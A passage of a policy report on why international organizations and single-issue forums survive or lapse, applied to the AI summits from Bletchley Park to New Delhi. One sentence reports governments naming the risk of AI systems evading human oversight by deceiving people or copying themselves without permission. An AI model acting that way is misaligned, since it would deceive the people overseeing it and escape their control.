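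Flexibility clauses, which let members withdraw or amend the agreement, had no clear effect on survival, although governments often negotiate them to prepare for unexpected events. Organizations that used majority voting had a high risk of ending in roughly their first ten years, but after that their risk was lower than that of organizations that decided by consensus.

Large organizations can still die. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) identified 21 major organizations that have died since 1815, or 10 percent of major organizations, compared with 33 percent of minor ones. An organization counted as major if it had many members, strong institutions or a substantial secretariat, so the comparison can't show which of these protected it. One of the 21 was the International Refugee Organization, which helped people displaced by the Second World War. When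 demand for its work declined, its members did not think its staff and experience were worth keeping.

### Organizations that exist but do little

Survival statistics count an organization as alive even if it does almost nothing. The political scientist Julia Gray studied this problem in *Life, death, or zombie?* (2018), which defines a "zombie" as an organization that continues to operate without making progress on its mandate. According to Dijkstra and Debre, Gray found that about half of international economic organizations were functioning, while the rest were dead or zombies. Trade organizations were more active when they had capable staff who could act without asking members for permission each time.

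Some organizations also stop and start again. One of Gray's examples is the Arab Maghreb Union, a group of North African states. It stopped meeting in 1994, when Libya refused to take its turn in the presidency, and resumed in 2012. A single refusal can stall a forum that depends on a rotating host, without any decision to close it.

An organization can also survive when its members no longer agree. Rivalry between France and Germany deadlocked a European conference on technical standards for railways from 1914 onward, but the conference formally outlasted the First World War, gained members, and did not dissolve until 1938.

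Debre and Dijkstra measured how far members' views diverged by comparing their votes in the UN General Assembly. Organizations with more divided members were no more likely to die, but they were more likely to be replaced, perhaps because governments sometimes escape a deadlock by starting a new organization. A long life is therefore poor evidence of cohesion, and a divided forum may be more likely to lose its work to a rival than to close.

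### When members leave

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas examined whether withdrawals cause organizations to die. They combined records of 532 organizations from 1909 to 2014, of which 136 died, with the 334 withdrawals governments announced in that period. They then checked whether an organization was more likely to die in the year after an announcement.

Withdrawals in general had no clear effect on an organization's risk of dying. The estimated hazard ratio was about 1.6, but the margin of error runs from roughly 0.4 to 6, so a large increase in risk is still possible. Several departures at once had no clear effect either. Governments usually leave because they disagree with the other members, who may find it easier to work together afterward. Only 7 percent of the organizations that died had ever had a member withdraw, so most deaths must have other causes.

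When a founding member left, by contrast, the risk of death was about five times as high. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that a founder's departure damages an organization's legitimacy, but acknowledge that the departure may be a symptom of decline. The International Tin Council would probably have failed even if two of its founders, the United States and Brazil, had not left in 1982. New technology was reducing demand for tin, and the council could not stop the price from collapsing in 1985 and died in 1990.

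Departures of economically powerful members were associated with survival. The study counted a member as powerful if its economy was in the largest fifth or the top three in the organization. It lists only five deaths among the 51 organizations that such a member left. However, the list omits the tin council, which died eight years after the United States left.

The estimate behind this result is so extreme that it implies almost no risk of an organization dying in the year after a powerful member announces its departure. Models usually produce such estimates when the data contain no deaths in the period, so it would be wrong to conclude that losing a powerful member makes an organization many times safer. The results for both founders and powerful members also lose statistical significance when the study uses the date a withdrawal took effect instead of the date it was announced.

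Many powerful states rejoin organizations they have left. By the study's count, the United States left 12 organizations between 1919 and 2011 and later rejoined six. Organizations whose departed members returned had a lower risk of death than others, but this is partly inevitable, because a government can return only to an organization that still exists.

Whether an organization survives a withdrawal also depends on what the departing member contributed. When the United States left the UN's industrial development agency in the 1990s, the agency lost a quarter of its budget. It cut its staff and reorganized, which persuaded Britain and Germany to stay. By contrast, the International Bauxite Association collapsed a few years after Australia, which produced 30 percent of the world's bauxite, announced in 1991 that it would leave. The remaining members can replace lost money more easily than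 lost control of the product that the organization was set up to manage.

### What applies to the AI summits

The AI summits would not appear in any of these datasets. They have no founding treaty or permanent secretariat, and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni explicitly excluded ad hoc conferences. One reason to study only formal organizations is that it is easier to tell when they have died. Under the ten-year rule, the summit series would not count as dead until 2037 if the Geneva summit in June 2027 turned out to be the last.

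Research on informal organizations is more relevant to AI summits. Debre and Dijkstra cite Vabulas and Snidal's finding, from a dataset of such organizations, that they are "remarkably durable". This is surprising because many theories predict that formal organizations will last longer, since governments have invested more in them and their officials have a reason to resist closure.

This durability has less encouraging explanations. An informal group costs little to keep, and its members can let it become inactive without any legal act, so it may appear active for years after it has stopped being useful. Vabulas and Snidal also count only groups that meet regularly, so a series that ended after one meeting would not be counted as an early failure. The AI summits have passed that point, but Vabulas and Snidal would probably exclude them too, because the participants are guests rather than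 members.

The findings on membership are hard to apply to AI summits. Members of a formal organization usually pay dues and often have diplomats and agencies that deal with it, so they have something to lose if it closes. A government that signs a summit declaration doesn't commit money or staff in this way. The 88 early backers of the New Delhi text therefore probably protect the series less than 88 members would protect a formal organization.

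The American and British refusals to sign in Paris were not withdrawals either, because an AI summit has no membership to give up. If the United States stopped attending, the statistics would support opposite predictions. It resembles a founder because it signed the first declaration, at Bletchley Park, and a founder's departure was associated with a higher risk of death. But it is also an economically powerful state, and the departure of such states had the opposite association. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas estimated the two effects separately, so their results don't show which would be stronger. The bauxite association may be a closer comparison, because American companies build many of the strongest AI systems. Other governments could pay for a summit without the United States, but they could not offer what those companies control.

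The survival advantage of technical work may be the most useful finding for AI. The summits are political meetings, whose hosts can change the subject from safety to investment. Developing common methods for measuring what AI systems can do would be closer to the work of the telegraph and postal unions. Governments and companies that had built these methods into their own rules would have a practical reason to maintain them, so a technical body responsible for the methods could outlive the summits that created it.

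## What happened to other single-issue forums

Some earlier summits on a single subject left working bodies behind, and others stopped. People mostly remember the forums that survived, so any comparison has to include the failures. The seven cases here give a reasonable spread. Each brought together governments from several continents to seek shared rules or principles on one subject. Four are series that governments took turns hosting, like the AI summits, on nuclear security, cyberspace, democracy and military AI. The other three are negotiations under a treaty or the United Nations, on the ozone layer, plastic pollution and autonomous weapons.

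These seven forums are not a random sample. The ozone agreement is the one scholars usually cite as a success, and the two forums on military uses of AI are closest in subject to the AI summits. Forums that collapsed after one meeting leave few records, so failures are probably still underrepresented. How each forum succeeded or failed is therefore more informative than the number that survived.

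### Nuclear summits with a planned end

In April 2009 President Barack Obama set a goal of securing the world's vulnerable nuclear material within four years, so that terrorists could not steal enough for a bomb. A year later he hosted the first Nuclear Security Summit in Washington. Others followed in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016. Between 47 and 53 countries attended each of the four summits. The series had no founding treaty and no secretariat. The hosts chose the guests, leaving out Iran and North Korea, and sherpas negotiated a communiqué by consensus.

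The communiqués committed governments to little, but governments could promise more on their own. Leaders brought national pledges, which diplomats called "house gifts". Ukraine promised in 2010 to give up its highly enriched uranium, which can be used in weapons, and shipped out the last of it days before the Seoul summit. From 2012, groups of governments also brought joint pledges, known as "gift baskets". In one of the most important, 35 countries agreed in 2014 to follow the security guidelines of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which are otherwise optional, and to let foreign experts review their arrangements. Russia, China, India and Pakistan stayed out but could not block the others' promises, and China and India joined two years later. The gift baskets put into practice Gilligan's idea of different obligations for different members.

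The number of countries with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material fell from 32 in 2012 to 24 in 2016, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit. Some of this decline would have happened without the summits, because the United States had been paying to remove such material for years before the first one. But the timing of Ukraine's last shipment suggests that the summits also gave governments deadlines that were embarrassing to miss in front of fifty other leaders.

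Russia attended the first three Nuclear Security Summits. In late 2014, after its relations with the West broke down over Crimea, it announced that it would skip the fourth. It objected that some fifty governments were drawing up instructions for organizations with far more members, such as the UN and the IAEA. Russia had the world's largest stock of weapons-usable material, so its absence mattered more than the absence of a dozen smaller countries would have. The other countries still met and agreed on a communiqué.

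The 2016 nuclear security summit was planned as the last. Leaders adopted action plans for five existing bodies, and about forty governments formed a contact group of officials. Five weeks later, an amendment adopted in 2005 that obliges countries to protect nuclear material inside their own borders came into force. Every summit had urged participants to ratify it.

The five bodies have fared differently. The Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, which the United States and Russia jointly led, suspended its meetings after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The IAEA, which has its own staff and budget, has kept holding ministerial conferences on nuclear security. But moving the work to the IAEA allowed any of its more than 170 members to object. Ministers at its 2024 conference failed to agree on a declaration, so the two co-presidents issued their own statement. Cooperation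 on nuclear security has continued, but at a lower political level and with less agreement.

### Cyberspace and democracy

The closest precedent for the AI summits is the Global Conference on Cyberspace. Britain held the first in London in November 2011, and Hungary, South Korea, the Netherlands and India hosted the next four, the last of them in New Delhi in November 2017. Britain, South Korea and India later hosted AI summits in the same order. Attendance grew from about 60 countries in London to more than 120 in New Delhi. The hosts mostly published chair's statements.

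The London conference's agenda had five themes, ranging from economic growth to cybercrime and international security. Weeks before the conference opened, Russia and China proposed their own code of conduct at the UN. They wanted governments to have more control over information online, while the conference's founders wanted an open internet. A chair's statement could describe this disagreement tactfully, but the conference series had no means of settling it.

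No government hosted a sixth conference. In 2018 the UN General Assembly created two competing groups on cybersecurity, one proposed by the United States and the other by Russia. The Russian-backed group was open to every UN member, and in July 2025 governments agreed to follow its successor with a permanent UN body. Governments kept discussing cyberspace, but in a forum where Russia and China had more influence. This fits Debre and Dijkstra's finding that organizations with divided members were more likely to be replaced.

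One product of the series did survive, the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which 42 governments, companies and international organizations founded at the 2015 conference in The Hague. It connects countries that need help to those that can provide it, including help with training emergency response teams and drafting national security strategies. The forum has a small secretariat, and a country can use its help without taking a position on who should control the internet.

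The Summit for Democracy depended much more on one leader. President Joe Biden invited about 110 governments to the first, held by video in December 2021. The United States co-hosted the second, in March 2023, with Costa Rica, the Netherlands, South Korea and Zambia. South Korea hosted the third a year later.

Deciding which governments were democratic enough to attend the Summit for Democracy caused quarrels from the start. Hungary, the only European Union member not invited, blocked a joint EU submission to the first summit. Pakistan was invited but declined. At the 2023 summit, 73 of roughly 120 invited governments endorsed an opt-in declaration, some with reservations about particular paragraphs.

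No government offered to host a fourth summit, and Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 with no interest in reviving a Biden project. Sharing the hosting across continents had not given the series a base outside Washington. Governments had made hundreds of national pledges, much like the house gifts of the nuclear summits, but had not assigned a permanent body to follow them up. The subject was also very broad, with pledges on corruption, elections, the press and surveillance technology.

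### Fewer signatures on military AI

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) cover military AI, which the main summit series has largely left alone. The Netherlands and South Korea started them in The Hague in February 2023. The Government of the Netherlands (2023) reported about 2,000 attendees, including people from companies, universities and campaign groups. Each summit has ended with an opt-in text that is not legally binding.

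| Summit | States present | Endorsers | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | 80 | 57 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Not invited |
| Seoul, September 2024 | 96 | 61 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Not invited |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 85 | 35 on the day, 45 by July | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The first row follows *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (Just Security). For Seoul, *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024) and *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, 2024) both give 61 endorsers.

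In A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the declaration on the day, according to a Reuters report published as Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). That figure is often repeated, but more governments signed later. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) reports 40 endorsers by 26 February, and the list in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later reached 45. That raised the endorsing share of those present from 41 to 53 percent, still well below the 71 percent in The Hague and 64 percent in Seoul.

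China endorsed the first summit's text, as Just Security and RSIS both record, although Reuters implied that it had endorsed neither of the first two. China stopped endorsing the texts after one summit and the United States after two, so A Coruña's was the first that neither country endorsed.

One possible reason for the decline is that the texts became more demanding. In 2023 governments agreed to keep talking and to share good practice. By 2026 they were considering 20 principles, including clear chains of command, risk assessments and sharing information on national oversight "where consistent with national security". Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. The simple model of an opt-in text predicts that fewer governments will endorse a text as it becomes more demanding.

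However, the new text was not very strong. RSIS found that the A Coruña text included only two of the five core recommendations made by an international commission set up after the first summit. The omissions included a binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and a permanent forum for discussion.

Politics outside the summit probably did as much damage. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe made some governments hesitate. Spain's list lacks five EU members: Poland, Slovakia and the three Baltic states. Four of these border Russia and rely heavily on American protection, so they had reason not to irritate Washington, though Finland and Norway also border Russia and both signed. American policy had also changed. The Biden administration had started its own declaration on military AI at the first summit, but the change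 of government in 2025 halted work on it, according to Harjani's *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit* (2026).

A few governments moved the other way, including Austria, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. It did not endorse the 2023 text but endorsed the 2026 one. India, Brazil and South Africa attended the first summit without endorsing its text, and they are not on the Spanish list either.

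For several months after the A Coruña summit, it was unclear whether there would be another. In June 2026 Kenya announced that it would host the fourth in Nairobi on 7 and 8 April 2027. Harjani suggests that the summit should set up working groups to write guidelines on specific problems instead of aiming mainly for another declaration. Officials would then have work to do between summits, and the number of signatures would no longer be the main measure of success.

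### The ozone agreement

Unlike any of these hosted series, the Montreal Protocol, which 24 governments and the European Economic Community signed in September 1987, could penalize governments for staying out. Besides the trade restrictions and the large gains for industrial countries that Barrett emphasized, three other features help explain why its commitments became more demanding as more countries joined.

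Few producers needed persuading, because a small number of companies in rich countries made most of the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals in question, which were used in refrigerators and spray cans. The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply. In 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs, and it expected to sell substitutes.

Money also helped bring developing countries into the Montreal Protocol. China and India refused at first to join, because they were just beginning to produce refrigerators on a large scale and rich countries had caused most of the damage to the ozone layer. In 1990 the parties created a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs, with 160 million dollars for its first three years and up to 80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. This was issue linkage within a narrow subject,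 since the money paid for refrigerators and factories and the deal involved no unrelated dispute.

The decision rule let governments tighten the limits without renegotiating the treaty. If they cannot reach consensus on cutting a chemical that the protocol already covers, a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing and the industrial countries can bind every party. The parties have never had to use this vote, but a government that knows it can be outvoted has less reason to hold out.

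The 1987 Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. By 1992 the parties had agreed to phase them out completely by 1996 instead. Every UN member has since joined, and a small secretariat in Nairobi collects data from all of them. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC had risen again. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted.

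### Plastics without a way to vote

Campaigners hoped that a treaty on plastic pollution would repeat this success. A committee open to all UN members began work in the second half of 2022 and aimed to finish by the end of 2024, according to IISD. The committee has a single subject and a secretariat from the UN Environment Programme, but it has not produced a treaty.

More than a hundred governments want the plastics treaty to limit how much plastic the world produces. Saudi Arabia, Russia and other large producers of oil and petrochemicals want it to deal only with waste. They would rather have no treaty than one with production limits, so compromise wording cannot easily win them over. The draft rules allow a two-thirds vote as a last resort, but several of these governments disputed that rule in 2023, and the committee has in practice sought consensus since then.

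The talks failed in Busan, South Korea, at the end of 2024 and again in Geneva in August 2025. In Geneva the chair, Luis Vayas of Ecuador, circulated two texts of his own, but neither won much support. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service for UN talks, he adjourned without setting a date for the next session, and it was unclear which document delegates would use. Vayas later resigned.

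The committee did vote on his successor in February 2026, after delegates could not settle on one candidate. In a secret ballot, 155 members voted, and Julio Cordano of Chile won in the second round. Campaigners quoted in EnviroNews Nigeria's *New Plastics Treaty talks chief* took this as proof that governments can vote when they have to, but choosing a chair is easier than outvoting the world's largest oil producers on a treaty they would then refuse to join. According to IISD (2026), Cordano wrote that an informal meeting in Nairobi, which ended on 3 July, was the first chance for substantive talks in ten months. The committee had no single draft to work from, and Cordano planned its next formal session for the end of 2026 or early 2027.

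Dozens of countries make plastic, almost every industry uses it, and no company can offer a substitute for all of it. These differences from ozone matter more than the difference in scope. Negotiators on ozone could deal with one group of chemicals at a time, whereas a treaty covering plastic from the oil well to the landfill is a single subject in roughly the sense that AI is.

### Autonomous weapons and the word "negotiate"

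Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision each time, are a much narrower subject. Governments have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus and are supported by a small UN staff.

An expert group on lethal autonomous weapons produced eleven non-binding principles in 2019. In 2023 it received a mandate to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). This let governments write the content before deciding whether it would be a treaty. The Dutch chair drafted a text and revised it after each session. In September 2025, 42 states were ready to negotiate on that basis, and a year later more than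 70 were. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the whole group agreed in September 2026 on a text that defines these weapons.

The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a critical account of the talks, describes how the text changed over the week. A clear majority first backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening the proposal's main parts were all in square brackets. On Friday afternoon delegates were discussing a "framework protocol", although few seemed to know what that was.

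At about two on Saturday morning, the draft mandate was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer promised a treaty, but Russia still objected. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone, and everyone accepted that version. The expert group now has two years to write the instrument, and governments will decide afterward whether it will be binding.

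Under consensus, the most reluctant member sets the limit on what a forum can agree. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), campaigners had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The size of this group affected the starting point of the talks but had little influence on the outcome.

Accounts differ on who was responsible. Løvold describes Russia rejecting one phrase after another on the last night, while the Swissinfo summary in Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, singles out the United States. Both governments opposed a treaty mandate, and the United States argued that voluntary norms should come first. Under consensus rules, a reluctant government can keep quiet while another objects, so a record of who spoke up will understate the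 opposition.

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The Swiss assessment has some merit, since Russia and the United States have agreed to take part in drafting. But either country can stop the draft from becoming a treaty in 2028, as it could in 2026.

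Governments dealt with military AI under three decision rules in 2026. Forty-five eventually signed February's opt-in text from A Coruña. In October, 163 supported a resolution on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Opponents could not block the resolution because the General Assembly decides by majority vote, but it does not bind them. In November, all 128 parties to the CCW accepted a text that committed them to little more than further drafting. The number of supporters varied from 45 to 163 largely because the texts involved different commitments and governments decided on them under different rules.

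A majority can also leave a forum and negotiate elsewhere. In 1996 the CCW's parties could agree only on modest limits on landmines, so Canada invited willing governments to write a ban outside the convention. In December 1997, 122 of them signed it in Ottawa. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but members have destroyed tens of millions of stored mines. Løvold wants supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons to take the same route. Its weakness is that the resulting treaty doesn't bind countries that stay out. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they would leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia.

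### What separates the forums that lasted

| Forum | Dates | States | Decision rule | Secretariat | Who left or refused | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Security Summits | 2010–2016 | 47–53 | Consensus, with opt-in gift baskets | None | Russia stayed away in 2016 | Ended as planned; other bodies took over the work |
| Global Conference on Cyberspace | 2011–2017 | About 60, later over 120 | Mostly chair's statements | None | No walkout | Lapsed, but left an expert forum |
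| Summit for Democracy | 2021–2024 | About 110–120 invited | Opt-in declaration in 2023 | None | Pakistan declined; the US lost interest in 2025 | Lapsed |
| REAIM | Since 2023 | 80–96 | Opt-in | None | China from 2024, the US in 2026 | Fourth summit due in April 2027 |
| Montreal Protocol | Since 1987 | 24 at first, now all UN members | Consensus, with a vote in reserve | Yes | China and India until the early 1990s | Phased out nearly all the chemicals it first covered |
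| Plastics treaty talks | Since 2022 | 155 voted in February 2026 | Consensus in practice | Yes | Oil producers refuse production limits | No treaty |
| Autonomous weapons talks | Since 2014 | 128 | Consensus | Yes | Russia and the US refused a treaty mandate | Drafting until 2028, legal status open |

The two forums in the table that lapsed without planning to, on cyberspace and democracy, had perhaps the broadest subjects of the seven, but they also had no secretariat and no mandate to meet again. The talks on plastics and autonomous weapons have both, so officials can schedule another session after a failure, and the meetings would stop only if a government objected. The survival of these talks is therefore weak evidence that a narrow subject keeps governments together.

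A forum's narrowness predicts the depth of its commitments even less well. Autonomous weapons are as well defined a subject as ozone-destroying chemicals, yet twelve years of talks have not produced one binding rule. The subjects differ in whether governments gain by going ahead without the objectors. A country that secures its own uranium makes theft less likely even if Russia does not take part. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions penalized countries that stayed out. A government that limits its autonomous weapons while its rivals do not may end up weaker, a problem that the Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called a "prisoner's dilemma" in A Coruña.

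The loss of a great power did not reliably end a series. The nuclear summits continued without Russia, and REAIM has found another host without the United States or China. The cyberspace conferences lapsed even though no country had withdrawn. The Summit for Democracy is the exception, but the government that lost interest in it was also its founder. This resembles the statistical pattern for formal organizations, in which only a founder's departure was associated with a clearly higher risk that the organization would end.

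A shortage of hosts may be a greater danger. The nuclear and cyberspace series each ended after six years, the first by design and the second because no government volunteered to host. The same governments often volunteer. South Korea has hosted a meeting in each of these four series as well as an AI summit, and three of those five meetings took place in 2024. The Netherlands has hosted or co-hosted a meeting in all four series. Hosting takes money and months of officials' time, so a series can lapse because a few foreign ministries have other priorities, even when its members have not fallen out.

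## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Like the nuclear and cyberspace summits, the AI summits have passed from host to host without a founding treaty. Each host has chosen a theme and led the drafting. Governments issued five joint texts at the first four summits, including two in Seoul, where leaders and ministers adopted separate texts.

| Text | Date | Countries | Other signatories | United States | China |
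|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1–2 November 2023 | 28 (29 since October 2024) | EU | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 21 May 2024 | 10 | EU | Signed | Did not sign |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 | EU | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris statement | 10–11 February 2025 | 58 | EU, African Union Commission | Did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi Declaration | 18–19 February 2026 | 86 at first, later 89 | EU, a UN agricultural fund | Signed | Signed |

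The two leading AI powers have both signed only the first text and the last.

### Bletchley Park: a small meeting about dangerous models

Britain called its meeting the AI Safety Summit and invited mainly countries with advanced AI industries. All 28 countries represented signed the declaration, as did the European Union, and New Zealand joined a year later.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) deals mostly with "frontier" AI, the signatories' term for what this report calls advanced AI. The signatories wrote that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, and that they were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to develop "respective risk-based policies", meaning that each government would write its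 own rules, which might differ with national law and circumstances. This probably made it easier for both the United States and China to sign, since neither had to accept the other's approach.

The Bletchley Declaration's most pointed passage said that developers of the most powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, including through testing, but the governments only encouraged them to be open about their plans. Britain added two projects of its own, which a minister described to Parliament: a report on the state of the science, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models.

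Besides safety, the signatories of the Bletchley declaration mentioned health, education and climate change, welcomed help for developing countries, and said they wanted to bring more countries into the work. Later hosts could therefore widen the agenda without contradicting the declaration.

### Seoul: two government texts and a company pledge

South Korea and Britain co-chaired the second summit six months later. It produced three main sets of promises by different groups, though people often speak of "the Seoul Declaration" as if it were the only result.

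Leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration on the first day. The ten were the G7 members plus Australia, Singapore and South Korea, and all had signed at Bletchley. The leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals", according to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), which reproduces the texts. In an annex, they promised cooperation between their AI safety institutes.

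The ministers' statement, issued the next day, had more signatories and much more detail. Ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative said AI systems could pose severe risks by giving criminals or terrorists meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, or by evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds beyond which such risks would be severe without safeguards, and aimed to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. They also recognized a growing role for governments in promoting outside evaluations of dangerous models, and planned to share test data and write testing guidelines together.

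Sixteen companies, including some from the United States, China, Europe and the Middle East, made separate promises called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Those that had not yet published a framework for measuring the risks of their models would do so before the French summit, according to the British government's press release *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, said companies would set levels of risk beyond which they would not release a model.

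Chinese industry was represented among the signatories in Seoul, but the Chinese government was not. Its officials attended in person and took part in the second day's discussions on safety, and Britain said it looked forward to working with them further. The leaders' text included a promise to protect "democratic values" and support for a code of conduct developed through the G7, either of which might have deterred Beijing. China also did not sign the ministers' statement, which contained neither. Brazil and Ireland, which like China had signed at Bletchley, were also missing from the ministers' list.

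### Paris: a larger summit with less about safety

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. Its final text, the "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet", prioritized wider access to AI, innovation without excessive market concentration, jobs, the environment and international coordination.

Published counts of the signatories vary. The list on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has 60 entries (58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission), as does the French version, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025). The Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), issued under the same date, has 73 entries. It omits Cambodia, lists Estonia twice, and includes bodies that are not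 governments, such as the software company Hugging Face and the university Sciences Po. The count of 60 is best for comparing governments.

The rise from 28 signatory countries at Bletchley to 58 in Paris exaggerates how far the series had spread. All 27 EU members signed in Paris, compared with six at Bletchley, where the EU had already signed as a body. Excluding EU members, the number of signatory countries rose only from 22 to 31.

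Nine signatory governments, including France, India, Kenya and Chile, founded a platform to support AI projects in the public interest. Signatories also announced an observatory on AI's energy use, with the International Energy Agency, and a network of observatories on AI's effects on employment. The platform's founders did more than the other signatories, much as groups of governments had done by bringing joint pledges to the nuclear summits.

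On safety, the governments praised the summits at Bletchley and Seoul and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The only risk they promised to keep addressing was to "information integrity", meaning mainly false or manipulated content. They did not mention thresholds, although ministers in Seoul had wanted proposals for them by then. CSIS found that many of the companies that had signed in Seoul met their commitments, but at the summit they talked about new products and none presented its safety framework.

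### The American and British refusals

The United States did not publish its objections to the Paris statement. Reuters reported that it gave no immediate explanation, and the Law Gazette reported that it declined to give its reasons. The best public evidence of the Trump administration's views is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit.

In *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*, Vice President Vance attacked "hand-wringing about safety" and warned that excessive regulation could kill a young industry. He said that American AI must stay free of ideological bias and must not become a tool for censorship. Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, reported that Vance complained that European rules on privacy and online content cost small companies too much. Vance also told other governments that buying cheap technology from authoritarian states would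 give those states a hold over the buyers' infrastructure, an apparent reference to China, which signed the statement the same day.

Little of this was about the statement itself, which required no government to regulate anything and did not mention the European laws. CSIS reports objections that fit the statement better, saying that American officials disliked its emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The signatories also reaffirmed that they would start a UN dialogue on AI governance, and listed gender equality among the subjects for global reflection.

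The administration was also very new. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) shows that on 4 February, fifteen days after Donald Trump took office, officials in Brussels were already arranging to endorse the statement. The Americans who had to decide whether to sign it probably had little part in writing it.

By contrast, a spokesman for Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, said the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with harder questions about national security, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*. The spokesman denied that Britain was following the United States. Ministers kept to this account. Two weeks later, Vallance (2025) repeated the objections in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written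 answer to a parliamentary question, and added that Britain agreed with much of the declaration. In a letter that July, Twycross (2025) pointed out that Britain had signed other agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

Part of the British complaint was fair. A footnote restricted the Paris statement to civil uses of AI, but governments could still have discussed cyberattacks or biological weapons made by criminals, as they had in Seoul.

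It is still an odd reason not to sign. In the line model, a government that wants a strong text still prefers a weak one to nothing, so only governments that want even less should refuse to sign a weak text. Britain must have seen some cost in signing that the model leaves out. It may have thought that signing would endorse a turn away from safety, or it may have wanted to avoid being on the opposite side from Washington. The official statements don't show which, but Britain's conduct a year later provides some evidence.

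### New Delhi: almost everyone signs

India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit and organized it around seven pillars, or "chakras", which covered skills, social empowerment, trustworthy systems, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth. Each pillar had one or more products, such as a charter on spreading access to AI or a shared library of successful uses of AI.

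By 21 February 2026, the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, counted 86 countries and two international organizations that had endorsed the declaration, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026), though some headlines reported 88 countries. Three days later, IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, which makes 89 countries. The list in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) dates from between these two counts, since it includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala. The two organizations on it are the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances farming in poor countries.

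This time the growth was real, as the number of signatory countries outside the EU doubled from 31 in Paris to 62 in New Delhi. The number of African signatories rose from three at Bletchley to seven in Paris and 12 in New Delhi. India had been the only South Asian signatory of the earlier texts, but five of its neighbors joined it in New Delhi.

The list also includes Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and the United States and Cuba. A text that all six governments could endorse probably required little of any of them.

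Companies also made promises in New Delhi, but of a different kind from those in Seoul. In one of two voluntary commitments, they agreed to help produce evidence on how people use AI and how this affects jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. Such evidence is useful to a labor ministry, but the commitment does not limit what a company may release.

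### Which of the first signatories stayed

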